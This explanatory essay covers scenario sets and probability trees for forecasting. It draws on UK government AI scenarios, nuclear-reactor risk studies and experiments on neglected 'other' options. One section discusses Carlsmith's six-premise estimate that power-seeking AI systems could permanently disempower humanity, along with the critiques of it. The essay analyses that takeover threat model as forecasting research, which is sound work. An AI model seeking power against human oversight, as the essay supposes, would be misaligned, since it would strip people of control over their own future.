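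Part of this contrast comes from a change in the scale. A capability of 3 in 2026 means AI that can do most of a remote employee's work, which might have scored 4 in 2023. If 3 counts as high, the new set includes capable AI with good security, but it still has no scenario in which capable AI has low adoption or open access.

The health ministry's two-way grid would have shown the problem. Slow Burn belongs in the corner with slow progress and limited use, and Take-Off in the corner with fast progress and wide use, but no scenario falls in the corner with fast progress and limited use. Planners can check any finished set this way by drawing a grid for every pair of dimensions. The 2026 set needs 15 grids, which have 60 corners in total. If 1 and 2 count as low and 4 and 5 as high, the five scenarios leave 26 corners empty. Some should stay empty, such as the one for low adoption and mass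 job losses from AI. Planners should be able to explain why each of the others is empty.

### Could the 2023 method have produced "Augmented Growth"?

Augmented Growth is the only scenario that the office describes as new. In it, AI can do most remote work by 2030, but people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment remains stable and allied countries agree on safety standards. The office added it to balance risks with opportunities. It was missing in 2023 either because the old dimensions could not describe it or because they could but the team did not select it. The first problem would call for a new dimension, and the second for another look at the rejected combinations.

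The five 2023 scales could describe most of the scenario, which would score 3 for capability, 3 for access, 5 for safety, 4 for use and 5 for cooperation. In the simpler version with two outcomes per scale, the closest combinations have high safety, wide use and high cooperation, which the experts consulted by GO-Science had judged to fit together well. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" already included the idea of AI helping workers without replacing them, with limited net job losses and shorter working weeks at some companies.

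This was therefore mainly a failure of selection, and a conscious one, since GO-Science described a positive AI future at length and explained why it built no scenario on it. Its methods chapter does not list the 13 shortlisted combinations, so it is unclear whether this combination was eliminated by the coherence test, the vote or the rule against favourable futures.

The dimensions did contribute a little by giving job losses a separate scale. The old "use" scale combined job losses with adoption, so it could not show that wide use might lead to either many job losses or few. That is one of the main differences between Transformation Economy and Augmented Growth.

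Adding the scenario also strained the rule against British policy action. In Augmented Growth, the countries that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, and Britain could hardly join such an agreement without a policy. The office was able to include a favourable scenario partly because it had, perhaps unintentionally, relaxed the rule that had helped to exclude one.

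### The planners' reply

Scenario planners can answer that much of this criticism misses the point, because scenarios are for stress-testing policies and a missing one doesn't spoil the other tests. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) states that its scenarios are "not intended to be exhaustive" and that the future will mix elements of several. It had argued in the earlier report that describing the full range of possibilities in every scenario would make the set useless to policymakers. Officials can also add their own shocks, such as a trend that unexpectedly stops, and the 2026 report includes an exercise for this.

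The reply is right only for outcomes that appear in at least one scenario in the set. Someone worried about high capability with low adoption can combine the technology from Take-Off with the obstacles from Slow Burn and work out what would follow. But none of the 2023 scenarios includes high global cooperation, and no scenario in either set includes a halt in progress, so readers cannot get these outcomes by mixing scenarios.

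The reply is also weaker when many people depend on the same scenarios. The office wants the 2026 set to serve as a shared baseline across government, which makes departments' plans easier to compare but could lead them all to overlook the same possibilities. Users may then narrow the set further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted it, it assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which all score 4 or 5 for adoption. It dropped Slow Burn, even though in that scenario public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare.

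The department reconsidered adoption as one of its uncertainties, so it may have discussed the possibility, but it had no ready-made story for it. It needed only one extra page, describing a 2030 in which AI can do most clinical paperwork but hospitals still can't get permission to use it.

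## Building a probability tree, and where it loses branches

To work out how likely a scenario is, planners usually break it into steps, assign each step a probability and combine these in a probability tree. The arithmetic is easy, but most of the problems come from routes left out of the tree and from how people's estimates change when they split a future into many pieces.

### One route, then three

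Suppose an official wants to know how likely it is that a country's card payment system will fail for a week or more before the end of 2030. The official thinks of a cyberattack that uses AI and splits it into four steps:

1. Criminals get hold of an AI model that can break into well-defended networks (80%).
2. If they do, some group attacks the payment system (50%).
3. If a group attacks, it gets through (50%).
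4. If it gets through, engineers need at least a week to restore the service (50%).

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the official can multiply all four: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%.

The tree has five ends. The story stops at the first step in 20% of cases, at the second in 40%, at the third in 20% and at the fourth in 10%. In the remaining 10%, the payment system is down for at least a week. These add up to 100%, but the first four ends mean only that no such attack caused a long failure. If the official reads them as futures in which people can always pay by card, that reading gives every other cause of failure a probability of zero.

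Now suppose there are two other routes, each with a 5% chance: a faulty software update, and a fire at the data centre that hosts the system. If the three routes are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. The chance of a long failure is therefore about 19%, nearly double the official's figure, although each missing route was only half as likely as the listed one. (Simply adding the three gives 20%, which counts some futures twice.)

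The total doesn't depend much on whether the routes are independent. It is 20% if no two occur together, and at least 10% however much they overlap. Dependence matters far more when several things must all fail. Suppose two backup generators each fail in 1 of 100 emergencies. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 10,000. If a flood ruins both in 1 of 500, the combined failure is about 20 times as likely.

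### Working forward and working backward

The official's tree runs forward in time, as a sequence of events linked by conditional probabilities. Engineers call this an event tree and often pair it with a fault tree, which works backward. *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984) notes that people sometimes confuse the two.

To draw a fault tree, an engineer writes the failure at the top and connects it to its causes through gates. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur. The engineer then works out the smallest combinations of basic faults that would produce the failure. A combination with only one fault is a weak point. Combinations of faults in identical parts also deserve attention. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) point out in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that a single manufacturing defect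 could make all those parts fail together.

A fault tree would have helped the official. With "card payments fail for a week" at the top, the official would have asked what else could cause that, and the software update and the fire are fairly obvious answers. But a fault tree only covers failures that someone thought to put at the top. The attackers might leave the payment system running and quietly change people's balances. The official is more likely to notice that possibility by working forward from the break-in and asking what the attackers could do next, so it makes sense to build both kinds of tree.

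Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that even a careful fault tree contains only the faults its analyst considers realistic. A reviewer may not spot the gaps either, since experiments suggest that people shown a tree with missing branches notice only part of what was left out.

### Long chains and long lists

Splitting a future into more pieces can lower or raise its estimated probability. Suppose a plan has 100 necessary steps, and each is 99% likely to succeed once the earlier ones have. The plan has about a 37% chance of success, because 0.99 to the power 100 is about 0.37. Suppose instead that a disaster could happen in 100 independent ways, each with a 1% chance. The disaster has about a 63% chance of happening, because the probability of escaping all 100 is again about 37%.

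Both answers are correct if the inputs are, but many people hesitate to give probabilities above 99% or below 1%. If each step of the plan is really 99.9% likely, the plan has a 90% chance of success. If each route to the disaster really has a 0.1% chance, the disaster has a chance of just under 10%. Someone can therefore make an outcome look unlikely by listing everything it requires, or likely by listing every way it could come about.

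An omission can make an outcome look too unlikely, if the tree is missing a route to it, or too likely, if the tree is missing a necessary step. A reader who finds a gap should work out which kind it is before adjusting the total.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a much-discussed chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wanted to estimate how likely AI systems were to permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and ruin its long-term prospects by doing so. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by acquiring power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

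| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
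| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The figures predate today's AI agents, so they are more useful now as an example of the method than as a forecast. Carlsmith called them unstable. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises. Modest changes to the premises would double the original estimate. For example, 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to about 10%.

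Carlsmith acknowledged that the product was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Someone without a strong incentive might still build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. A company might deploy one by accident. Systems that lack one of the three properties might still seek power. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also excluded two other dangers from the start: AI that gives power to the wrong people, and AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power. Quoting 5% as his estimate of the total risk from AI therefore leaves out those branches too.

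By his own figures, at least one premise fails in about 95% of futures. Adding one or two percentage points for other routes implies that power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe in only 1% or 2% of those futures. In more than a third of them, nobody can build the systems at all, which leaves little room for other routes. Across the rest, the chance of catastrophe would have to be about 9% for the unlisted routes to add as much risk as the listed one. Two people who disagree about the total can each estimate that chance, which is easier than judging whether the argument "misses something".

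### The dispute over multi-step estimates

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that the method was partly responsible for the number. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain gives each step a probability of around 50%. Multiplied together, six such steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Critics call this the multi-stage fallacy.

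Soares's deeper point is that people tend not to raise their estimates of the later steps enough when the earlier ones come true. If the first two or three steps of a detailed prediction come true, the reasoning behind it is probably sound, so the later steps should look much more likely than they did at the outset. Carlsmith had listed this problem in his report, and he agreed with Soares that some hidden factor could link the steps. He suggested a very fast AI takeoff or general incompetence in human institutions.

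Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many things to happen, so a low estimate can be reasonable, as it would be for winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack on the same New Year's Day. He thought his own argument needed at least three separate claims, namely that AI arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail. On missing routes, he thought several of his premises were part of almost any story in which AI takes power, and he doubted that the exceptions accounted for most of the risk.

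Estimates made with the chain give some support to each side. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tried it before looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4% in the Alignment Newsletter. Soares got 69% from the same six premises, so using the chain doesn't guarantee a low answer. But he got 77% from a version with three premises, so splitting the argument further lowered his estimate by 8 percentage points, even though he was watching for this effect. Carlsmith's three-premise version came to about 5%, like his longer one, but he had deliberately kept the two consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference.

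Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made only catastrophe depend on several conditions all holding. Carlsmith had tried rewording the argument in terms of survival, but in that version humanity survived if any one of several things went well. In Soares's example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without having all three.

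That answer is right, and it also makes the survival chain a lower bound. A forecaster who accepted both sets of numbers would have 5% for the listed route to catastrophe and 22.5% for the listed route to survival. The other 72.5% would belong to futures that neither chain describes. Few people would notice this gap from one tree, because they would assign everything outside it to the opposite outcome. Building a second tree for that outcome takes little work and shows how much a forecast leaves unexplained. Philosophers have begun to describe the survival side in more detail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, for instance, examine "survival stories", including one in which AI becomes extremely powerful but people succeed in giving it human values.

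### Maps of the debate and conditional trees

A single chain allows only one way to reach each step. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tried to avoid this by mapping the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, based on a literature review and consultation with experts. In the map, several technologies can lead to highly capable AI, progress can then be sudden or slow, and control can be lost in different ways. The map can also include probabilities, entered through software.

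The MTAIR map includes some futures that Carlsmith's chain leaves out. In his second premise, much of the 20% chance of weak incentives came from the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do the work instead of one system that plans. His chain doesn't follow that possibility any further. The map treats widely distributed intelligence without a single planning agent as one form advanced AI could take, so a user can ask what might go wrong in that future. But the map grew out of existing debates, so it would probably omit a danger that no participant had raised.

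For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with excellent records at forecasting many kinds of events. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100, then named earlier events that would raise or lower that probability. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or didn't happen.

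These trees have an advantage over a simple chain because they cover both cases, whether or not an event happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks a certain warning event has a 10% chance, and that extinction would have a 20% chance after the event and a 2% chance without it. The total risk is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%. A chain that ran only through the warning event would give 2% and miss nearly half the risk. The forecaster can count the other routes without naming them, although a probability for unnamed routes gives little help in preparing for them.

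The team scored each question by how much its answer would be expected to change a forecaster's mind. They compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular ones from forecasting platforms, and nine of the new questions scored higher than all ten. For events up to 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The measured advantage was similar for later dates but wasn't statistically significant. All these figures are rough because there were only eight forecasters.

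The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be weak. Learning the answer would, on average, remove only about 6% of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The rest must depend on other events, some of which may not be among the 75.

The design of the interviews also left out branches. They normally followed one path of growing danger through three dates. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, though interviewees could assume that an earlier event in the path had happened. These rules make sense for choosing what to watch, since people would rarely learn much from a question about a near-impossible event, but they exclude a catastrophe that begins with something improbable. Thirteen of the 21 experts already put the chance of extinction above 10%, so less worried experts might have chosen different paths.

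People can find some missing branches by comparing trees. The experts in the study tended to learn most from questions about AI capabilities and whether developers had made AI safe, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a forecaster who finds an unfamiliar factor in someone else's tree can add it to their own, or can put their own probabilities into the other person's tree and see what forecast results.

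Newer work has moved towards modelling particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, but completeness is still an open problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk, because analysts can model only a few scenarios and have no objective test for when they have enough. Such a model can still help a regulator compare two safeguards, but it is much less suitable for showing that a system's risk is below a legal limit.

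The term "lower bound" is accurate only if the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high. A model that omits the ways defenders adapt could overstate the danger. Jackson and colleagues add that most models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. With ten estimates, there are 45 pairs that might be linked. Jackson and colleagues also describe a recent framework that traces paths forward from an AI system's abilities and backward from possible harms, which should catch some routes that either direction alone would miss.

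### What nuclear power's trees left out

AI risk models can't be checked against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none, but nuclear engineers have compared large probability trees with real accidents for half a century. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

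A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed two American reactors, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Its event trees started with a problem, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and branched on whether each safety system then worked. The team used fault trees to estimate the probability that each system would fail. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

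In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the NRC. The group concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities, though it couldn't tell whether they were too high or too low. It also held that no tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, so analysts can only try to show, with reasonable assurance, that whatever they left out contributes little. But it supported the method and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable.

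Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so coolant drained away. The emergency cooling started as designed, but misleading instrument readings led the operators to think the reactor held too much water. They cut the flow, and about half the core melted.

The trees in the 1975 study included a relief valve that fails to close, and the study identified small coolant leaks as a serious danger. It considered errors such as leaving a valve in the wrong position, but it didn't adequately represent trained operators misreading the situation and turning down equipment that was working. It also analysed a different design from reactors like the one at Three Mile Island, where routine disturbances opened the relief valve much more often and gave it more chances to stick.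 Engineers had already seen much of the sequence in 1977 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where a valve stuck open and operators cut the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the fault in time.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 also combined a familiar failure with an underestimated cause. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, then a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three cores melted. The 1975 study included a total loss of mains and generator power as one of the more important dangers at Surry. But it concluded that natural disasters such as floods added little to the risk, and it examined reactors one at a time, so it had no branch in which several reactors on one site failed together and explosions at one hindered work at the others.

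The plant's owner had more specific information. It designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but in 2008 its own engineers calculated that a large earthquake off the coast could send a wave of more than 15 metres at the site. The company did not build defences against such a wave before 2011. This was mainly a misjudgment, because the company knew of the possibility but treated it as too uncertain to act on. A tree with a branch for the tsunami would have helped only if someone had also given that branch a realistic probability.

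The total could badly mislead someone who applied it to reactors in general, and readers who take a number from a tree often forget which system the tree described. By the end of March 2011, the world's power reactors had operated for about 14,000 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 per year, we would expect less than one melted core, but at least five had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. This rough comparison is harsh on the study, which covered two American reactors and made no claim about Soviet designs. The three meltdowns at Fukushima also shared a cause.

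### In defence of the 1975 study

The study's supporters can point out that it was more useful than the rules of its time. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error mattered more. The Lewis group repeated this finding in 1978 and complained that neither research nor regulation adequately reflected it. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission noted that, by the study's estimates, American reactors had run long enough for an accident of that kind to be expected.

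This defends the method better than it defends the estimated total probability of a serious accident. The trees identified the right broad classes of accident, but regulators were slow to act on them. Most of the trees' omissions were links between failures, such as operators disabling a working system or one flood removing several backups. Missing links distort the total most, because its low value comes from multiplying the small chances that separate safeguards will fail.

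The industry responded by using more trees. As Stamatelatos and colleagues recount, nuclear companies took up this kind of risk assessment after Three Mile Island, and the NRC issued a handbook on fault trees in 1981. The NRC now treats the results as one input to a decision, alongside engineering rules. Its guidance on uncertainty distinguishes known gaps from gaps nobody has recognised. If a model leaves out fires, for example, a plant's owner can add them or use a deliberately pessimistic estimate to show they wouldn't change the decision. The NRC relies on safety margins, several layers of protection and continued monitoring for dangers nobody has recognised.

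In 2012, after Fukushima, the NRC also ordered every American nuclear plant to prepare for losing all alternating-current power in an extreme external event, including at every reactor on the site at once. Plants had to be able to keep their reactors and spent fuel cool. They bought portable pumps and generators that work much the same way whether the cause is a flood, a storm or an earthquake. The official worried about card payments could likewise plan for a week without them before finding every way they might fail.

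## Why "everything else" is given too little probability

A catch-all option only works if forecasters give it enough probability. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people usually give it too little, even when they know the subject well and have just read that the list of options is probably incomplete.

### The car that wouldn't start

In the best-known of these experiments, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked students why a car might fail to start (*Fault Trees*, 1978, reprinted in 2012). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and the main results.

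One group of 93 students saw a fault tree with six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. The seventh branch was "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many delays each branch caused. Their answers had to add up to 100.

The psychologists showed pruned trees to two smaller groups. They removed the branches for starting, ignition and mischief for 29 students, and the branches for battery, fuel and engine for another 26. Both groups still had "all other problems", and the psychologists warned them in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

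The students with the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. On the tree without the first three branches, "other problems" should therefore have received the sum of all four, 46.8%, but it received 14.0%. On the tree without battery, fuel and engine, it should have received 61.1% but received 22.7%.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience did the same task. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The second group should have given "other" 44.1% but gave it 21.5%.

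For comparison, the table also shows the answers expected from people who forgot the missing branches entirely. They would divide the 100% among the remaining branches, including "other", in the same proportions as the full-tree group.

| Who saw which tree | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" after complete forgetting | "Other" in the experiment | "Other" with full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
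| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who weren't shown starting, ignition and mischief answered almost exactly as if those causes didn't exist. The mechanics went about a third of the way from ignoring the missing causes to the right answer. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, written for CIA analysts, interprets the experiment as showing a much larger effect in non-mechanics. The figures fit Heuer's interpretation better, though with so few mechanics the size of their advantage is very uncertain.

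The "right" answers in the last column come from the full-tree groups' estimates, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend on which list they see, but not how often cars fail for unlisted reasons. This limits what we can conclude from it about AI, where nobody has anything like repair records.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a starting failure, whatever its cause, was less likely than people who saw the full tree did. An incomplete tree can therefore distort estimates of both the share of failures that come from unlisted causes and the overall probability of failure. The official in the payment-system example could make both mistakes by drawing only the route through a cyberattack.

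### Forgotten causes, vague categories and trusted lists

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) distinguishes three possible explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. The distinction matters to a planner because each explanation calls for a different remedy.

Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. If the tree doesn't list "battery", fewer flat batteries come to mind, and "other" seems nearly empty. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo studied the bias in managers in 1988, and their remedy was to have people add more causes to the tree before estimating. This should help, but only as far as people can think of the missing causes. The business students who listed their own goals missed more than half of them, so an extended tree will usually still be incomplete, and people may underrate its smaller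 catch-all too.

The ambiguity explanation is that people remember the missing causes but count them under a neighbouring branch. The car tree made this easy by listing cold weather both as a cause of a weak battery and as a reason for engine oil to thicken. Someone whose tree had no battery branch might have counted a failure on a cold morning as an ignition fault. The results partly fit this explanation. On the tree without battery, fuel and engine, the share for ignition grew to 2.4 times its size on the full tree, but the share for mischief grew to only 1.4 times. Forgetting alone should have increased both by the same factor. With 26 students, the difference could also be chance. The remedy is to define each option precisely enough that two people would sort the same event in the same way.

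The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included anything important. The instructions described the named branches as "major deficiencies", so a student could reasonably infer that anything missing was minor. This explanation is less convincing for mechanics, who know from their own work that starter motors fail. But credibility probably matters a great deal for official AI scenarios. A reader who assumes that the Government Office for Science would have included anything important will give little probability to the rest. To correct that estimate, the reader would need a list of what the office left out.

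Knowing the subject helps with all three, but not enough. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), Chezy Ofir found that when a fault tree left out reasons, people who knew more were more accurate and less biased but still didn't fully adjust for the missing reasons.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggested that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. For example, people may judge "AI progress stops because of a war, a law, a shortage of chips or any other reason" more likely than "AI progress stops", even though both descriptions cover the same futures.

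In the theory, each description A has a level of support, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, state the central assumption as a pair of inequalities. If A covers the same event as "A₁ or A₂", and the two parts don't overlap, then

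s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The left-hand inequality means that unpacking a description, by naming its parts, increases its support or leaves it unchanged. The right-hand one means that when people judge each part separately, the supports add up to at least the support for the named parts judged together. People judge a catch-all as a whole, without its parts being named, so it loses support in both ways.

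Suppose a forecaster compares "progress continued" with everything else that could happen by 2030. "Progress continued" has a support of 5. Everything else consists of five possibilities, each of which would have a support of 1 if the forecaster considered it separately. The probability of "progress continued" would then be 5 / (5 + 5), or 50%. But if the forecaster lumps the five together and they keep only 60% of their total support, or 3, the probability of "progress continued" rises to 5 / (5 + 3), or 62.5%. The probability of everything else falls by a quarter, from 50% to 37.5%, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

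The same loss produces subadditivity, in which people judge the whole less probable than the sum of their judgments of its parts. For example, four outcomes might have equal support, with exactly one certain to happen. If a person judges each outcome against the other three as a group, and those three keep only half their support, each outcome gets 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four judgments add up to 160%. With only two outcomes, each has a single alternative, so no support is lost through grouping and the total should be 100%.

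In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 Stanford students and staff that a student was certainly majoring in one of four subjects: economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They also named one course the student had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major at different points in a long questionnaire. All but seven gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

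The totals were also higher for statistics and Western civilisation, courses that seem typical for all four majors, than for French literature and physics. Koehler and colleagues explain this by supposing that people look less carefully into the alternatives when the option they are judging has strong evidence. In their model, the alternatives keep a fraction 1 − βs(A) of their support, where s(A) is the support for option A and β is a positive number estimated from the data, so the alternatives keep less of their support when the evidence for A is stronger. In another of their experiments, information that made every murder suspect look guiltier raised the total probability of guilt across the suspects.

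This result is awkward for anyone who writes detailed scenarios. A report that argues persuasively for slow, moderate and rapid progress gives readers more reason to believe each of them. It adds no support for "anything else", and it may make readers less inclined to ask what other possibilities there are.

Brenner and Koehler suggest how the neglect could happen. Someone judging whether a popular politician will be re-elected may think of reasons the politician could lose, such as a scandal, without considering why each challenger might win. Likewise, a forecaster could give different estimates after considering "Why might AI not take off?" than after considering "What would happen instead?", and only the second question requires the forecaster to think about the alternatives.

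### Doctors and "none of the above"

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested how well doctors allow for diagnoses they haven't thought of. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half did the same with a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

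With the short list, "none of the above" received 50% on average. The long list split the same possibilities into three extra diagnoses and "none of the above", which together received 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

These doctors did far better than the car students. They gave half their probability to unnamed diagnoses, perhaps because appendicitis is such an obvious cause of this kind of pain. Still, the named diagnoses did not gain equally from the neglect. Since the answers had to total 100%, ectopic pregnancy must have averaged about 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one, so it changed much less than gastroenteritis. Shrinking every listed option in proportion, the default for making room for a catch-all, would have missed this. (Both figures for gastroenteritis are also close to an equal share of the options on the list,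 a third and a sixth, so a pull towards equal shares may explain part of the change.)

Forgetting can't explain the next result. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert doctors in Tel Aviv, and each judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
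| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Doctors already know that a patient who doesn't die within a year lives longer than that. The boundaries between periods were also clear, so most of the ambiguity in the car tree was absent. The doctors seem to have given extra weight to whichever period the question named. With 52 doctors the total is imprecise, but even the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval was 134%.

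Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people simply overrate whatever a question asks about. They gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half judged the probability that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and half the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. Support theory predicts a total of 100% for two outcomes, whereas overrating both would have pushed it higher. The result suggests that the error comes from comparing a specific possibility with an unspecified group of them.

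Another objection is that the doctors treated the list as a hint. A colleague who asks about a particular disease probably has a reason, so it makes sense to take that disease more seriously. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute. They reply that the heart attack experts knew other doctors were judging the other outcomes, and that the effect has also appeared when people knew the experimenters had picked the option at random. These replies are good for the heart attack case but weaker for the woman with abdominal pain, because a doctor could reasonably have thought a kidney infection was worth considering if the list named it.

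The wording of a list can affect decisions as well as probability estimates. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus, a disease of the immune system, who had a fever and a headache. All of them were told that many diagnoses were possible. Of the students whose text named only sinusitis as an example, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those whose text also named four more serious conditions. The phrase "many outcomes are possible, including slow progress" in a planning document could affect a ministry's decisions in much the same way, even though it excludes nothing.

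### Search planners and the "rest of the world"

People who plan searches for lost hikers and hunters draw a search area on a map, divide it into segments and give each segment a probability. They also give a probability to the "rest of the world", a catch-all for everywhere outside the area. But according to *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012), the most common reason for not finding someone in reasonable time is that the person left the search area and the planners extended it too late.

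Hill showed a map of a forest where a deer hunter had gone missing to 32 men who were trained in search planning and had planned an average of 26 real searches each. At first, they gave an average probability of 80% to the hunter being in the search area and 17% to the hunter being in the rest of the world. Half then judged the five segments of the search area, and the other half judged five places where the hunter could have left it. Finally, everyone estimated the two overall probabilities again.

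Planners who had considered the exits raised their average estimate for the rest of the world from 19% to 22%, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.038) but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had unpacked. Eight of those 11 were in the more experienced half. That could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that experience protects against the effect.

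Subadditivity was much more common, appearing in 25 of the 32. The planners who judged the five exits one by one gave them probabilities that added up to 72% on average, nearly four times the 19% they had first given to the hunter being outside. Yet when they returned to the overall question, they answered 22%. Most of them seem either not to have added up their own answers or not to have believed the total.

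They may have been right not to believe it. The case was fictional, so it had no correct answer, and 72% could be much too high. People who judge possibilities one at a time overestimate each one, including those that belong in the catch-all. Hill therefore suggests that planners consider how the person could have left the area before they judge the segments, but he warns that this could make them abandon the original area too soon. Searchers often walk past a lost person without noticing, and small children can be especially hard to find. As a compromise, he proposes that half the planners unpack the search area while the other half unpack the rest of the world.

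### When naming examples lowers the estimate

Unpacking a category into examples can sometimes lower its judged probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave a category a lower probability when its description named a few unusual members followed by "or any other" than when it gave only the category's name. This result contradicts the left-hand inequality in support theory. People had apparently judged the whole category by the weak examples. If a facilitator describes the catch-all as "a solar storm destroys the data centres, or anything else", participants might give it a lower probability than they would have given "anything else" alone.

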